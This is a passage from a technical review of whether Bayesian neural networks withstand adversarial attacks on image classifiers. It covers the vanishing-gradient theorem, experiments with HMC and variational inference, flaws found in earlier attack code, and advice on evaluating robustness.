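In the next step of the 2020 argument, Carbone and colleagues start with a network whose orthogonal gradient at some input is $v$ and construct a second function that agrees with the network everywhere on $\mathcal{M}$ but has orthogonal gradient $-v$ at that input. They add a small local function that is zero on $\mathcal{M}$ and has orthogonal gradient $-2v$ at the input. A large enough network can approximate the result, so some setting of the weights has the same fit and the opposite gradient.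 In the last step, they assume an uninformative prior, under which all networks that agree on $\mathcal{M}$ have the same posterior density, and conclude that the orthogonal gradients cancel in the posterior average.

For the gradients to cancel, networks with opposite slopes must have equal posterior probability. If three quarters of the probability is on networks with a slope of $+1$ and one quarter is on networks with a slope of $-1$, every network has an opposite, but the average slope is 0.5. Equal densities don't guarantee equal probability, because one kind of network may occupy a larger volume of weight space. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge the equal-probability requirement, and they describe the earlier result as a conjecture that they now prove.

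Their proof uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $K(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a BNN with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian priors becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. The theorem then needs these assumptions:

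- The kernel depends on the two inputs through their dot product or the squared distance between them. For the kernels of infinitely wide, fully connected networks, it may also depend on the lengths of the inputs.
- The data manifold is a linear subspace, meaning a flat surface through the origin.
- The BNN is infinitely wide.
- The average is over the exact posterior.

The conclusion is that, for every $x$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

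$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\nabla_x^{\perp} f(x,w)\big] = 0,$$

where $\nabla_x^{\perp}$ is the part of the gradient orthogonal to $\mathcal{M}$. This holds for any number of training examples and doesn't require zero loss. The part of the gradient along $\mathcal{M}$ can still be large if the fit is poor.

The proof is short for a dot-product kernel, $K(x,x') = g(x\cdot x')$. After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the mean of the Gaussian process at $x$ is

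$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, g(x\cdot x_i),$$

where the numbers $\alpha_i$ depend on the training data and the assumed noise but not on $x$. Let $v$ be a unit vector orthogonal to $\mathcal{M}$. The slope of the mean in that direction is

$$v\cdot\nabla m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i).$$

Every training input lies in $\mathcal{M}$, so every $v\cdot x_i$ is zero, and so is the sum. For instance, if $\mathcal{M}$ is the line $x_1 = x_2$, then $v$ is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, and its dot product with a training point such as $(3,3)$ is zero. With a squared-distance kernel, the factor $v\cdot x_i$ becomes $2v\cdot(x-x_i)$, which is zero for the same reason. In classification, the mean score before conversion to a probability has the same form with different $\alpha_i$.

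The same result follows from symmetry, without infinite width. Reversing the component along $v$ of every first-layer weight vector in a fully connected network leaves its outputs on all the data unchanged, because inputs in $\mathcal{M}$ have no component along $v$. The mirrored network therefore has the same likelihood, and it also has the same prior density if the first-layer prior is a Gaussian that is the same in every input direction. Mirroring also preserves volume in weight space, so the two networks count equally in the average and their opposite slopes along $v$ cancel. This supplies the equal probabilities that the 2020 argument lacked. It depends on $\mathcal{M}$ being flat, because no such reflection leaves every point of a curved manifold in place unless the whole manifold fits inside a lower-dimensional subspace.

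Non-Bayesian ensembles can have the same symmetry. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, the orthogonal weights of an ordinarily trained network stay at their initial values, which are as likely to be positive as negative. The average over a very large ensemble of such networks would have no orthogonal gradient either. Carbone and colleagues thought the posterior was unlikely to be the only ensemble with this property.

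The MAP estimate has no orthogonal gradient even without averaging, because the orthogonal weights don't affect the fit and the Gaussian prior sets them to zero. Melamed and colleagues find a corresponding effect during training, where $T$ steps with weight decay $\lambda$ and step size $\eta$ shrink the bound on the orthogonal gradient by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. Starting from smaller random weights also helps. Under the theorem's assumptions, a BNN therefore has no advantage over a well-regularised single network in the directions where its gradients cancel.

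### A test on a line

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theorem on data from the line $x_1 = x_2$, with the target function $0.2x_1^2 - x_1$. They trained networks with one hidden layer, using either HMC or stochastic gradient descent, and measured the average size of the orthogonal gradient at 70 points on the line. In the table, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise that the Bayesian model assumes in the target values.

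| Hidden units | HMC, $\sigma = 0.4$ | HMC, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0556 | 0.1127 | 0.4337 |
| 64 | 0.0613 | 0.0539 | 0.2612 |
| 512 | 0.0132 | 0.0479 | 0.1234 |

At 512 units and $\sigma = 0.4$, the orthogonal gradient is about nine times smaller for HMC than for ordinary training, but at $\sigma = 0.1$ it is only 2.6 times smaller. The gradient along the line hardly changes with width, staying at about 1.2 to 1.3 for HMC and 1.5 for ordinary training. This is expected because the target function slopes in that direction.

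The results are consistent with cancellation, but they compare an average of many networks with a single network. If the orthogonal slopes of ordinarily trained networks are independent with mean zero, averaging about 87 of these networks would reduce the gradient by the same factor of nine. The paper attributes the decline with width to the BNN approaching its infinite limit, but the symmetry argument suggests another cause. With a prior that treats both coordinates alike, the exact average would be zero at every width, so any remaining gradient would come from imperfect sampling.

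### What a zero average gradient leaves open

Individual networks still have gradient components orthogonal to $\mathcal{M}$, and Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the variance of these components does not vanish. With the dot-product kernel, the slope along $v$ has variance $g'(\|x\|^2)$ before and after training, because data in $\mathcal{M}$ carry no information about that slope. In a linear model with a standard Gaussian prior, this variance is 1. The slope averages to zero over the whole posterior, but generally not over a finite set of sampled networks.

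Even if the gradient is zero at one point, the output can also change a lot further away. Suppose the averaged score along some orthogonal direction is $1 - 50t^2$, where $t$ is the distance from the manifold. The slope at $t=0$ is zero, but at $t=0.2$ the score has fallen to $-1$ and the label has flipped. PGD can exploit this once it leaves the manifold, because the gradient there need not be zero, and many versions of PGD start from a random point in the $\epsilon$-ball. This problem doesn't arise with a pure dot-product kernel, because the mean $m(x+tv)$ is the same for every $t$. But the kernels of infinitely wide networks usually also depend on the length of the input, so the mean can change with distance.

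Whether an input has adversarial examples depends on how far it is from the region that the network assigns to another class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies this region, which it calls a perceptual manifold, in many image classifiers. The squared distance from random images to this region was about 600 for the classifiers with the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. In a second test, the distance from random noise was a reliable proxy for the distance from natural images. On this account, classifiers are vulnerable because the regions they assign to each class have too many dimensions, and a gradient at a single point on the data manifold cannot reveal how many there are.

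Real data manifolds are also curved. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the direction orthogonal to the circle at the input $x=(1,0)$ is $v=(1,0)$. A training point at an angle of 0.2 radians has $v\cdot(x-x_i) = 1-\cos 0.2 \approx 0.02$, and one at an angle of 1 radian has 0.46. These terms are small for nearby points but never negative, so they don't cancel one another. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the theorem to hold approximately on curved manifolds, since many kernels give weight mainly to nearby training points. This is plausible, but they don't bound the error. Melamed and colleagues list curved manifolds as an open problem for their own theorem.

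In the flat case, a network's size matters less than its inputs, but any argument that relies on Gaussian processes has to account for finite width. Carbone and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given BNN is to the infinite-width limit. Later work such as *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) seeks provable bounds on the error of approximating finite networks with mixtures of Gaussian processes.

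FGSM makes small errors in the cancellation more serious because it moves each pixel by the full $\epsilon$, even if that pixel's gradient component is only $10^{-12}$. Both papers acknowledge that tiny gradients with meaningful signs could still produce effective attacks.

### A finite set of networks

The sign step makes a large difference when the average is over a limited number of networks. Suppose that an input has 784 gradient components, and that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the posterior. Averaging 100 independent networks leaves components with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so a typical component has a size of about 0.08. If the output is roughly linear over the step, moving every pixel by 0.3 in the direction of its sign changes the averaged output by

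$$0.3 \times 784 \times 0.08 \approx 19.$$

The same attack on one network would change its output by about 188, so averaging has reduced the effect tenfold. But a change of 19 is still large for most classification scores. With $N$ networks and $d$ inputs, the change is

$$\epsilon\, d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}},$$

and it would take about 35,000 networks to bring it down to 1. The 100 networks also move together. Each one's output changes by about 19 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, so roughly 99 of the 100 move in the harmful direction, even though their gradients were independent.

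If each component keeps the same variance, the change in the averaged output also grows in proportion to $d$. Experiments on real classifiers show an effect in the same direction. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares the same images at different resolutions and reports that the average squared change per pixel needed for an untargeted attack fell from 0.00067 at a resolution of 64 to 0.00004 at 400. The study leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional space, the structure of real data or the networks.

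Carbone and colleagues found that the components of the average gradient on MNIST shrank towards zero as they averaged over more sampled networks, and took this as evidence that the theorem's conditions were approximately met. But the average of $N$ independent gradients with mean zero shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ anyway, and an attacker who uses only the signs of its components can still benefit from it.

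Some of the zero gradients were also numerical errors. Feng and colleagues examined the code and found that very large scores caused overflow, which set the gradient to zero for a large share of inputs. They don't dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but they don't think it explains the reported robustness, which disappeared once they corrected the errors.

Part of the correction was to attack the loss of the averaged prediction instead of the average loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, each network's gradient is $-\nabla p/p$, where $p$ is its probability for the correct label, so networks that are already badly wrong can dominate the gradient of the average loss. An attacker may then waste effort on networks that are already fooled.

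A defender could draw new networks for every prediction. In the example above, a step computed against one set of 100 networks would change the output of a fresh set by zero on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.84. Redrawing the networks removes the part of the gradient that is due to chance, but not any part that remains in the full posterior average. An attacker with access to the posterior can estimate that part by drawing more samples. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for attacks that aim to shift the model's predictions towards a chosen value. The gradient of the attacker's objective is a product of two expectations, and the method uses separate posterior samples for each. The paper also describes an attack on the entire predictive distribution.

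### An early test with redrawn networks

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, had already measured the effect of redrawing the networks. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one for each class. They fitted logistic regression to the squared coordinates of 1,000 training points, with a broad Gaussian prior. This model is simple enough for accurate posterior sampling. The MAP model made fewer than one error per 100,000 ordinary test points. The attacker could move anywhere on the correct sphere to find the point where the model was most confident in the wrong class.

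| Method | Confidence on ordinary points | Worst error found | Same points, new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.000 | 0.999 | n/a |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Posterior sampling, better prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

The second column gives the average probability of the correct class, and the last two give probabilities of the wrong class. With posterior sampling, much of the attack's success depended on the particular 1,000 networks it targeted. When Bekasov and Murray drew a new set, the probability of the wrong class at the same points fell from 0.558 to 0.205. The bootstrap ensemble, which trains each model on a random resampling of the data, gave almost no protection, and the attacks carried over to new models trained in the same way.

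Carbone and colleagues cite the bootstrap result in support of their theory, arguing that resampling the data makes models differ along the data manifold but not in orthogonal directions. However, the attack in this experiment never left the sphere, so it did not use orthogonal gradients. The result does show that the source of variation among networks matters.

The prior also had a large effect. The better prior, which allowed all the weights to share a common value, reduced the worst error to 0.341 and restored full confidence on ordinary points. Bekasov and Murray chose it because they knew the correct boundary was a sphere, so every direction was equivalent, and nobody has comparable knowledge about photographs. They also found that limited numerical precision made gradients vanish, two years before the paper by Carbone and colleagues, and avoided this by first optimising a more stable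 lower bound on the attack's objective.

### Conditions that would rule out adversarial examples

Another early approach relied on the model's uncertainty rather than on gradients cancelling. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) count an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about it. For two classes and a threshold of 0.1, the predicted probability must be below 0.1 or above 0.9. A wrong but uncertain prediction would therefore reduce robust accuracy without counting as an adversarial example.

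They prove that two conditions are sufficient. The first is that every network in the average classifies all the training points with complete certainty and the architecture has all the symmetries of the data. For example, if moving a cat a few pixels to the left never changes its label, it never changes the prediction either. The proof treats every such transformed training point as another training point. The second condition is that epistemic uncertainty rises quickly enough away from all these points.

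The proof starts from the continuity of the averaged prediction, which means each training point has a small ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and correct. By the second condition, the mutual information between label and weights exceeds the entropy of a 0.1/0.9 prediction everywhere outside these balls. The total entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so the predicted probability there must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The model is therefore confident only inside the balls, where its predictions are correct.

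The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith state that they have not proved that such a BNN exists. The balls may also be much smaller than an attacker's budget, in which case the model would often respond to an attack by declining to answer. The symmetry condition is meant to keep the model from declining ordinary inputs as well. On the concentric spheres, for example, a model with built-in rotation symmetry needs only one training point per sphere. Without that symmetry, an idealised BNN would be uncertain about nearly every new point. Carbone and colleagues object that nobody knows how to check whether a network has all the symmetries of a real dataset.

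Gal and Smith tested how close HMC comes to the ideal, using artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. A generative model had produced the images from two underlying variables, so the data manifold was a two-dimensional surface in pixel space. Their attack was an iterated gradient method with momentum that drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient. With a budget of 0.1, the attack changed 14% of the BNN's labels, and random noise of the same size changed 10%. For an ordinary network, the attack changed 52% and noise changed 3%. With a budget of 0.2, the attack changed 32% of the BNN's labels and noise changed 23%, compared with 97% and 3% for the ordinary network.

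The attack thus did little better than noise against the BNN, as the cancellation theory predicts. But the gradient from a single random network is a poor estimate of the average gradient over the posterior, so a stronger attacker would have averaged the gradients from many networks at each step. The BNN was also far more sensitive to random noise than the ordinary network.

### Putting the attacker into the model

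Cancellation and rising uncertainty are both supposed to protect a BNN trained without accounting for attacks. Some theoretical work instead changes the posterior itself. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) treats the attacker's change to the input as another random variable and averages over it when fitting the weights. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the usual likelihood with one for the worst input within the attacker's budget, and bounds the resulting error on new data for both the ordinary and the modified posterior.

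Linear regression is a useful test because its exact posterior has a simple formula, so neither finite width nor poor sampling can explain a failure. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the posterior average of that gradient must be nonzero along the data for the model to predict anything. Averaging can cancel the part of the gradient orthogonal to the data, but an attacker can still use the part along the data. In the experiments, the modified posterior was consistently more robust than the ordinary one.

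## Do Bayesian neural networks withstand attacks in experiments?

For BNNs sampled with HMC, published accuracies on MNIST under PGD range from 0.57% (Feng and colleagues) to 97.0% (Carbone and colleagues). The two groups used different attack budgets and networks, and errors in Carbone and colleagues' code made their attacks too weak. When Feng and colleagues ran corrected attacks at standard budgets, BNNs did no better than single networks. They did not re-test the more recent results from Bortolussi and colleagues, which still favour BNNs.

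### The favourable results

Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on MNIST and FashionMNIST, using HMC, VI or stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, which all follow gradients. The attack budget was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST. Against the BNNs, each step used the average gradient of 50 sampled networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

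| Data and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, SGD | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| FashionMNIST, SGD | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |

On MNIST, PGD lowered the HMC network's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and the SGD network's by 65.0. Under PGD, the HMC network was 53.0 points more accurate than the SGD network on MNIST, but only 22.9 points more accurate on FashionMNIST. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to FashionMNIST being harder. The networks fit it less well, so they are further from meeting the conditions of the vanishing-gradient theorem.

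The HMC network also misclassified 8.6% of unaltered MNIST digits, compared with 1.6% for the SGD network. Part of its robustness may come from this poorer fit. According to Feng and colleagues, Arno Blaas and Stephen Roberts had earlier varied the prior of a BNN trained with VI and found that a narrow prior kept the output from changing quickly with the input, which made the network more robust but less accurate. A fairer comparison for the HMC network would have included an ordinary network regularised until its accuracy also fell to about 91%.

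Bortolussi and colleagues also trained more than 1,000 networks with different widths, depths and other settings. For each one they measured how far FGSM moved the predicted probabilities, averaged over $N$ test images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_w[f(x_j,w)] - \mathbb{E}_w[f(\tilde{x}_j,w)]\,\big\|_\infty.$$

The more accurate HMC networks were also more robust, as were the wider ones, whereas the more accurate SGD networks tended to be less robust. The trend was less clear for VI, with accuracy and robustness weakly negatively correlated on MNIST. The HMC trend is expected from the theorem, because wide and accurate networks come closest to meeting its conditions.

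This study has two problems. The budget differed between training methods according to how robust each was on average, so the results show trends within a method but cannot rank the methods. The study also used only one attack, FGSM. If a network is so confident that its computed gradient rounds to zero, FGSM doesn't change the image, and the network gets a perfect robustness score. Accurate networks are often the most confident, so this numerical failure could produce the same trend.

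### Attacks that do without the gradient

One way to check for this is to attack without computing gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues used ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which only needs to query the model. It changes one pixel $i$ slightly in each direction and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(x+he_i)-\mathcal{L}(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is the image with a 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is a small number. ZOO did much less damage to BNNs than to ordinary networks, and HMC networks were again the most robust. The authors chose it because it had worked against networks with masked gradients. But ZOO estimates the same gradient that FGSM computes. If the predicted probability rounds to exactly 1 on both sides of the image, the two losses are equal and the estimate is zero too. The authors also kept the attack settings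 of the larger study, in which the budget depended on the training method.

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared ZOO with two other approaches. One trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions and then attacks the imitation with gradients. The other is a genetic algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Draw a set of random changes from the $\epsilon$-ball.
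2. Add each change to the image, query the BNN and record the loss.
3. Compare randomly chosen pairs of changes and keep the one with the higher loss.
4. Combine the survivors, alter some of the results at random, and repeat.

The experiments covered five ways of approximating the posterior, with the same attack budgets of 0.1 and 0.05. Against HMC networks on MNIST, PGD had almost no effect, leaving accuracy near 95%. ZOO was about as effective as PGD, the imitation network was considerably more effective, and the genetic algorithm was the most effective, finding adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that had withstood gradient attacks. On FashionMNIST, the genetic algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30% for HMC networks, but PGD was the strongest attack against the other approximations. The networks closest to ordinary training fell to about 10% accuracy on MNIST under PGD alone.

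Yuan and colleagues gave PGD only five steps, so some of its failures may be due to the short search. Even so, an attacker who knows the weights can do everything that an attacker with only queries can do. If the query-only attacker does better, the other has used the weights badly, usually because of gradient masking. Yuan and colleagues concluded that gradients can mislead an attacker of BNNs, but noted that the HMC networks were still considerably more robust than ordinary networks usually are.

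An even simpler check is to compare attacks with random noise, as Carbone and colleagues did. On 500 images, they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, and they ran FGSM and PGD at the same budget. The HMC network's accuracy on MNIST was 85.0% under random changes and 97.0% under PGD. Random changes therefore fooled the network on 75 images and PGD on only 15, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 60 images. For VI on FashionMNIST, accuracy was 74.4% under random changes and 91.6% under PGD.

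Carbone and colleagues took these results as a sign that vanishing gradients make FGSM and PGD ineffective. That describes the two attacks fairly, but the random test alone shows that at most 85.0% of the MNIST images could have been safe at this budget.

### How to attack an averaged prediction

The favourable experiments also used a weaker objective than they could have. Let $p_j$ be the probability that sampled network $j$ gives to the correct label, and let $\bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j p_j$ be the averaged prediction. Each network has its own loss, $\ell_j = -\log p_j$. An attacker can average these losses, which gives the gradient

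$$\nabla_x\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ell_j\Big) = \sum_j \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_x \ell_j,$$

or take the loss of the averaged prediction, which gives

$$\nabla_x\big(-\log \bar p\big) = -\frac{\sum_j \nabla_x p_j}{\sum_k p_k} = \sum_j \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}\,\nabla_x \ell_j.$$

The last step uses $\nabla_x p_j = -p_j\nabla_x\ell_j$. Both gradients are weighted sums of the networks' own gradients. The average loss weights every network equally, whereas the loss of the average weights each network by its share of the probability on the correct label. The second attack therefore gives little weight to networks that are already wrong.

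The two gradients can even have opposite signs. Suppose there are three labels and two networks. Network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. Network B gives the correct label 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each. Averaged over the two networks, the correct label's probability is 0.455, the highest of the three. Now suppose brightening one pixel by 0.1 raises the correct label's score (before the softmax) by 2 in network A, lowers it by 2 in network B, and changes no other score.

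The slope of the score is therefore 20 in A and −20 in B. The gradient of a network's loss is $-(1-p_j)$ times its slope, which is −2 for A and 19.8 for B. The average of these two gradients is 8.9, so an attacker who follows it brightens the pixel. The gradient of the loss of the averaged probability weights them by 0.989 and 0.011 instead, which gives −1.76, so an attacker who follows that gradient darkens the pixel. The table gives the averaged probabilities.

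| | Correct label | Each wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.455 | 0.273 |
| After following the average loss | 0.493 | 0.253 |
| After following the loss of the average | 0.309 | 0.345 |

The attack on the average loss improves the prediction, because pushing B, which was already wrong, further into error also makes A more confident in the right answer. The attack on the loss of the average prediction flips the label.

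The general reason is that $-\log$ is convex, so the average loss is never lower than the loss of the average. An attacker can therefore greatly raise the average loss without raising the loss of the average, which determines the prediction. With 100 networks, for example, driving one network's probability to zero makes the average loss infinite but lowers $\bar p$ by at most 0.01. The two losses are identical for a single network, so using the average loss weakens attacks on BNNs but not on ordinary networks, which biases the comparison in favour of BNNs.

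### What was wrong with the earlier code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code for the experiments by Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues. The attacks in that code averaged the gradients of the separate losses, as described above, and had two other faults.

One error was a double softmax. Standard attack software takes a network's raw scores and applies the softmax itself, but a BNN's averaged output already consists of probabilities. Applying the softmax again squeezes these probabilities together. With ten labels, the loss for a certain and correct prediction becomes 1.46 instead of zero, and the loss for a certain and wrong one becomes 2.46 instead of infinity.

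The other fault was the numerical overflow described earlier, in which very large scores set the gradient to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{-104}$ rounds to zero. If the correct label's score is at least 104 higher than every other score, the computed probabilities are exactly 1 for that label and 0 for the others, and the gradient is zero. If this happens in every sampled network, the gradient gives FGSM and PGD no direction in which to change the input. Accuracy under attack then stays close to accuracy without an attack, as it did in the 2020 results.

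Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, so a gap of 300 became 3, and tested the resulting images on the original network. After all the corrections, accuracy under PGD fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.19% for HMC and from 93.8% to 0.07% for VI. Under FGSM, it was 11.62% for HMC and 51.45% for VI.

These drops are partly due to a larger budget. Carbone and colleagues used 0.1, whereas Feng and colleagues used 0.3. Some networks that fail completely at 0.3 would keep part of their accuracy at 0.1, but Feng and colleagues give no corrected figure for these networks at 0.1. We therefore cannot tell how much of the fall from 97.0% to 2.19% is due to the errors alone.

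Two other cases show more clearly how much such errors can inflate measured accuracy at a fixed budget. In code for a regularised BNN by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues, the attack followed the gradient of one randomly chosen network, with a step size many thousands of times larger than the budget. Correcting the evaluation at a budget of 0.16 lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.38% to 4.22%. The code of Wicker and colleagues, which had the double softmax and the averaged gradients, gave an HMC network 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST at a budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues reported around 6% after correction.

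As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, none of this counts against the vanishing-gradient theorem, whose conditions none of the tested networks meets.

This re-evaluation did not check the 86.4% figure for HMC in the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues, which comes from a different network and a later set of experiments. The 2024 revision of their paper still defines the attack by the averaged gradient and does not cite Feng and colleagues. It also contains a possible sign of masking. On MNIST, 15-step PGD lowered the HMC network's accuracy by only 1.2 points more than one-step FGSM did, compared with 11.5 points more for the VI network.

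### Networks with equal accuracy

Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs, using HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, ordinary VI and function-space VI, which places the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights. They attacked the loss of the averaged prediction with 40 steps of PGD, using perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The results below, in per cent, are for a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They did not run HMC on CIFAR-10 because of the compute it requires.

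| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26 | 21.44 | 0.57 | 6.73 | n/a |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39 | 10.19 | 0.52 | 5.37 | 4.23 |
| VI | 99.21 | 2.60 | 0.64 | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Function-space VI | 99.27 | 41.94 | 0.60 | 5.45 | 5.18 |
| Ordinary network | 99.34 | 37.18 | 1.10 | 8.02 | 4.74 |

All five networks have nearly the same accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits, so a poorer fit can't explain any difference in robustness. Under PGD, their accuracies hardly differ. The ordinary network has the highest accuracy on both datasets, leading HMC by about one percentage point or less on MNIST and by 1.29 points on FashionMNIST. Accuracies vary much more under FGSM, from 2.60% for VI to 41.94% for function-space VI on MNIST. Function-space VI loses this apparent robustness entirely under PGD, so a researcher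 who had used only FGSM could have wrongly concluded that it was robust.

The HMC experiments on MNIST differ in several ways at once:

| | Carbone and colleagues | Bortolussi and colleagues | Feng and colleagues, re-test | Feng and colleagues, own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PGD steps | 15 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Objective | Average loss | Average loss | Loss of the average | Loss of the average |
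| Accuracy, no attack | About 95% | 91.4% | 95.89% | 99.26% |
| Accuracy, PGD | 97.0% | 86.4% | 2.19% | 0.57% |

A budget of 0.3 is standard on MNIST, and Feng and colleagues chose their budgets partly because standard models fail completely at them. But a BNN with a modest advantage at 0.1 could also fail at 0.3, so they repeated the attacks at smaller budgets while varying the prior, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Accuracy at small budgets depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed, and BNNs had no marked advantage. This is the most relevant evidence against the claim of Bortolussi and colleagues, although it comes from different networks.

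These experiments are weaker evidence about the exact posterior than readers might assume from the label "HMC". Feng and colleagues took 20 steps for each draw, discarded the first 100 draws and kept the next 100, for a total of 4,000 steps. Bortolussi and colleagues also took 20 steps per draw and kept 250 draws. In their large study, Izmailov and colleagues took 70,248 steps for a single draw. The networks and step sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but short runs like these probably explored only a small part of the posterior. Feng and colleagues trained their HMC network on 10,000 MNIST images and report an accuracy of about 96% in an appendix but 99.26% in their main results, so it is unclear which settings produced the main figures.

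According to Feng and colleagues, Blaas reported the first negative result in a 2021 Oxford thesis, which found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST. In the same year, Adaku Uchendu and colleagues claimed a marginal improvement from VI, and Yutian Pang and colleagues claimed a surprisingly large one, but neither group released code that others could check.

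### Ten networks against a hundred

The attacks by Feng and colleagues used only 10 sampled networks at each step, although the prediction under attack was an average over 100. They found that 10 were enough. If gradients cancelled across the posterior, a change computed from 10 networks would have no effect, on average, on networks outside that group.

The gradients don't have to be very similar for such an attack to work. Suppose each pixel's gradient has a part of size 0.1 that all the networks share, plus an individual part with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who averages 10 networks gets the sign of the shared part right for only about 62% of the pixels. But an image has 784 pixels, and with a step of 0.3 per pixel this small majority shifts the score of a network outside the ten by

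$$0.3 \times 784 \times 0.1 \times (0.62-0.38) \approx 6$$

on average. All the other networks shift in the same direction, so averaging 100 of them doesn't reduce the effect. PGD can also draw new networks at each step, which lets the errors in its estimates partly cancel over the run.

The success of these attacks on VI and dropout is therefore good evidence that the sampled networks share a substantial part of their gradients. This is unsurprising for VI, which often produces a narrow distribution of similar networks. The evidence is weaker for HMC because Feng and colleagues kept only 100 draws, so the 10 networks used at each step of the attack must have come from the same 100 that made the prediction. If the attack chose a new 10 at each of the 40 steps, each network had a 98.5% chance of appearing at least once, so the attacker used nearly all of them.

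In Bekasov and Murray's experiment on concentric spheres, an attack on a well-sampled posterior lost more than half its effect when they drew new networks from that posterior. Attacking one set of HMC draws and measuring accuracy on another would show how much of the gradient the networks share.

### Newer claims and the evaluation advice

From the errors they found, Feng and colleagues drew up advice for testing BNNs:

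- Attack the loss of the averaged prediction.
- Apply the softmax only once.
- Fix the normalisation layers during the test, but leave random components such as dropout switched on.
- Check throughout the attack that the gradients have not vanished.
- Increase the budget until the model fails. If it doesn't fail, look for masked gradients and attack a single network or a fixed set of samples.
- If PGD fails, try a stronger standard suite such as AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.
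- Design the attack for the way the model will be used, including its uncertainty if users will rely on that.

Later work has followed this advice unevenly. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) propose priors that push most weights close to zero and report that the resulting BNNs are robust to attack. They tested networks with 16 hidden units that classified breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements of cell nuclei. They applied FGSM separately to each of 100 sampled networks and counted an outcome as "safe" if no label changed. With their best prior, 76.1% of the outcomes were safe, compared with 58.3% for a Gaussian prior.

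Arnstad and colleagues set out to estimate the probability that a network drawn from the posterior has an adversarial example nearby, so attacking the networks separately is appropriate. This doesn't measure the robustness of the averaged prediction, since each network gets its own altered input and no single input has to fool them all. The larger problem is that FGSM takes only one step. Their definition of safety requires that no allowed change alters the label, but their test shows only that one particular change didn't. The true share of safe outcomes could be much lower.

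The priors might rank the same under a stronger attack, but the results for function-space VI under FGSM and PGD give reason to doubt it. All four models in the comparison were BNNs, so the test can't show whether a BNN is more robust than an ordinary network.

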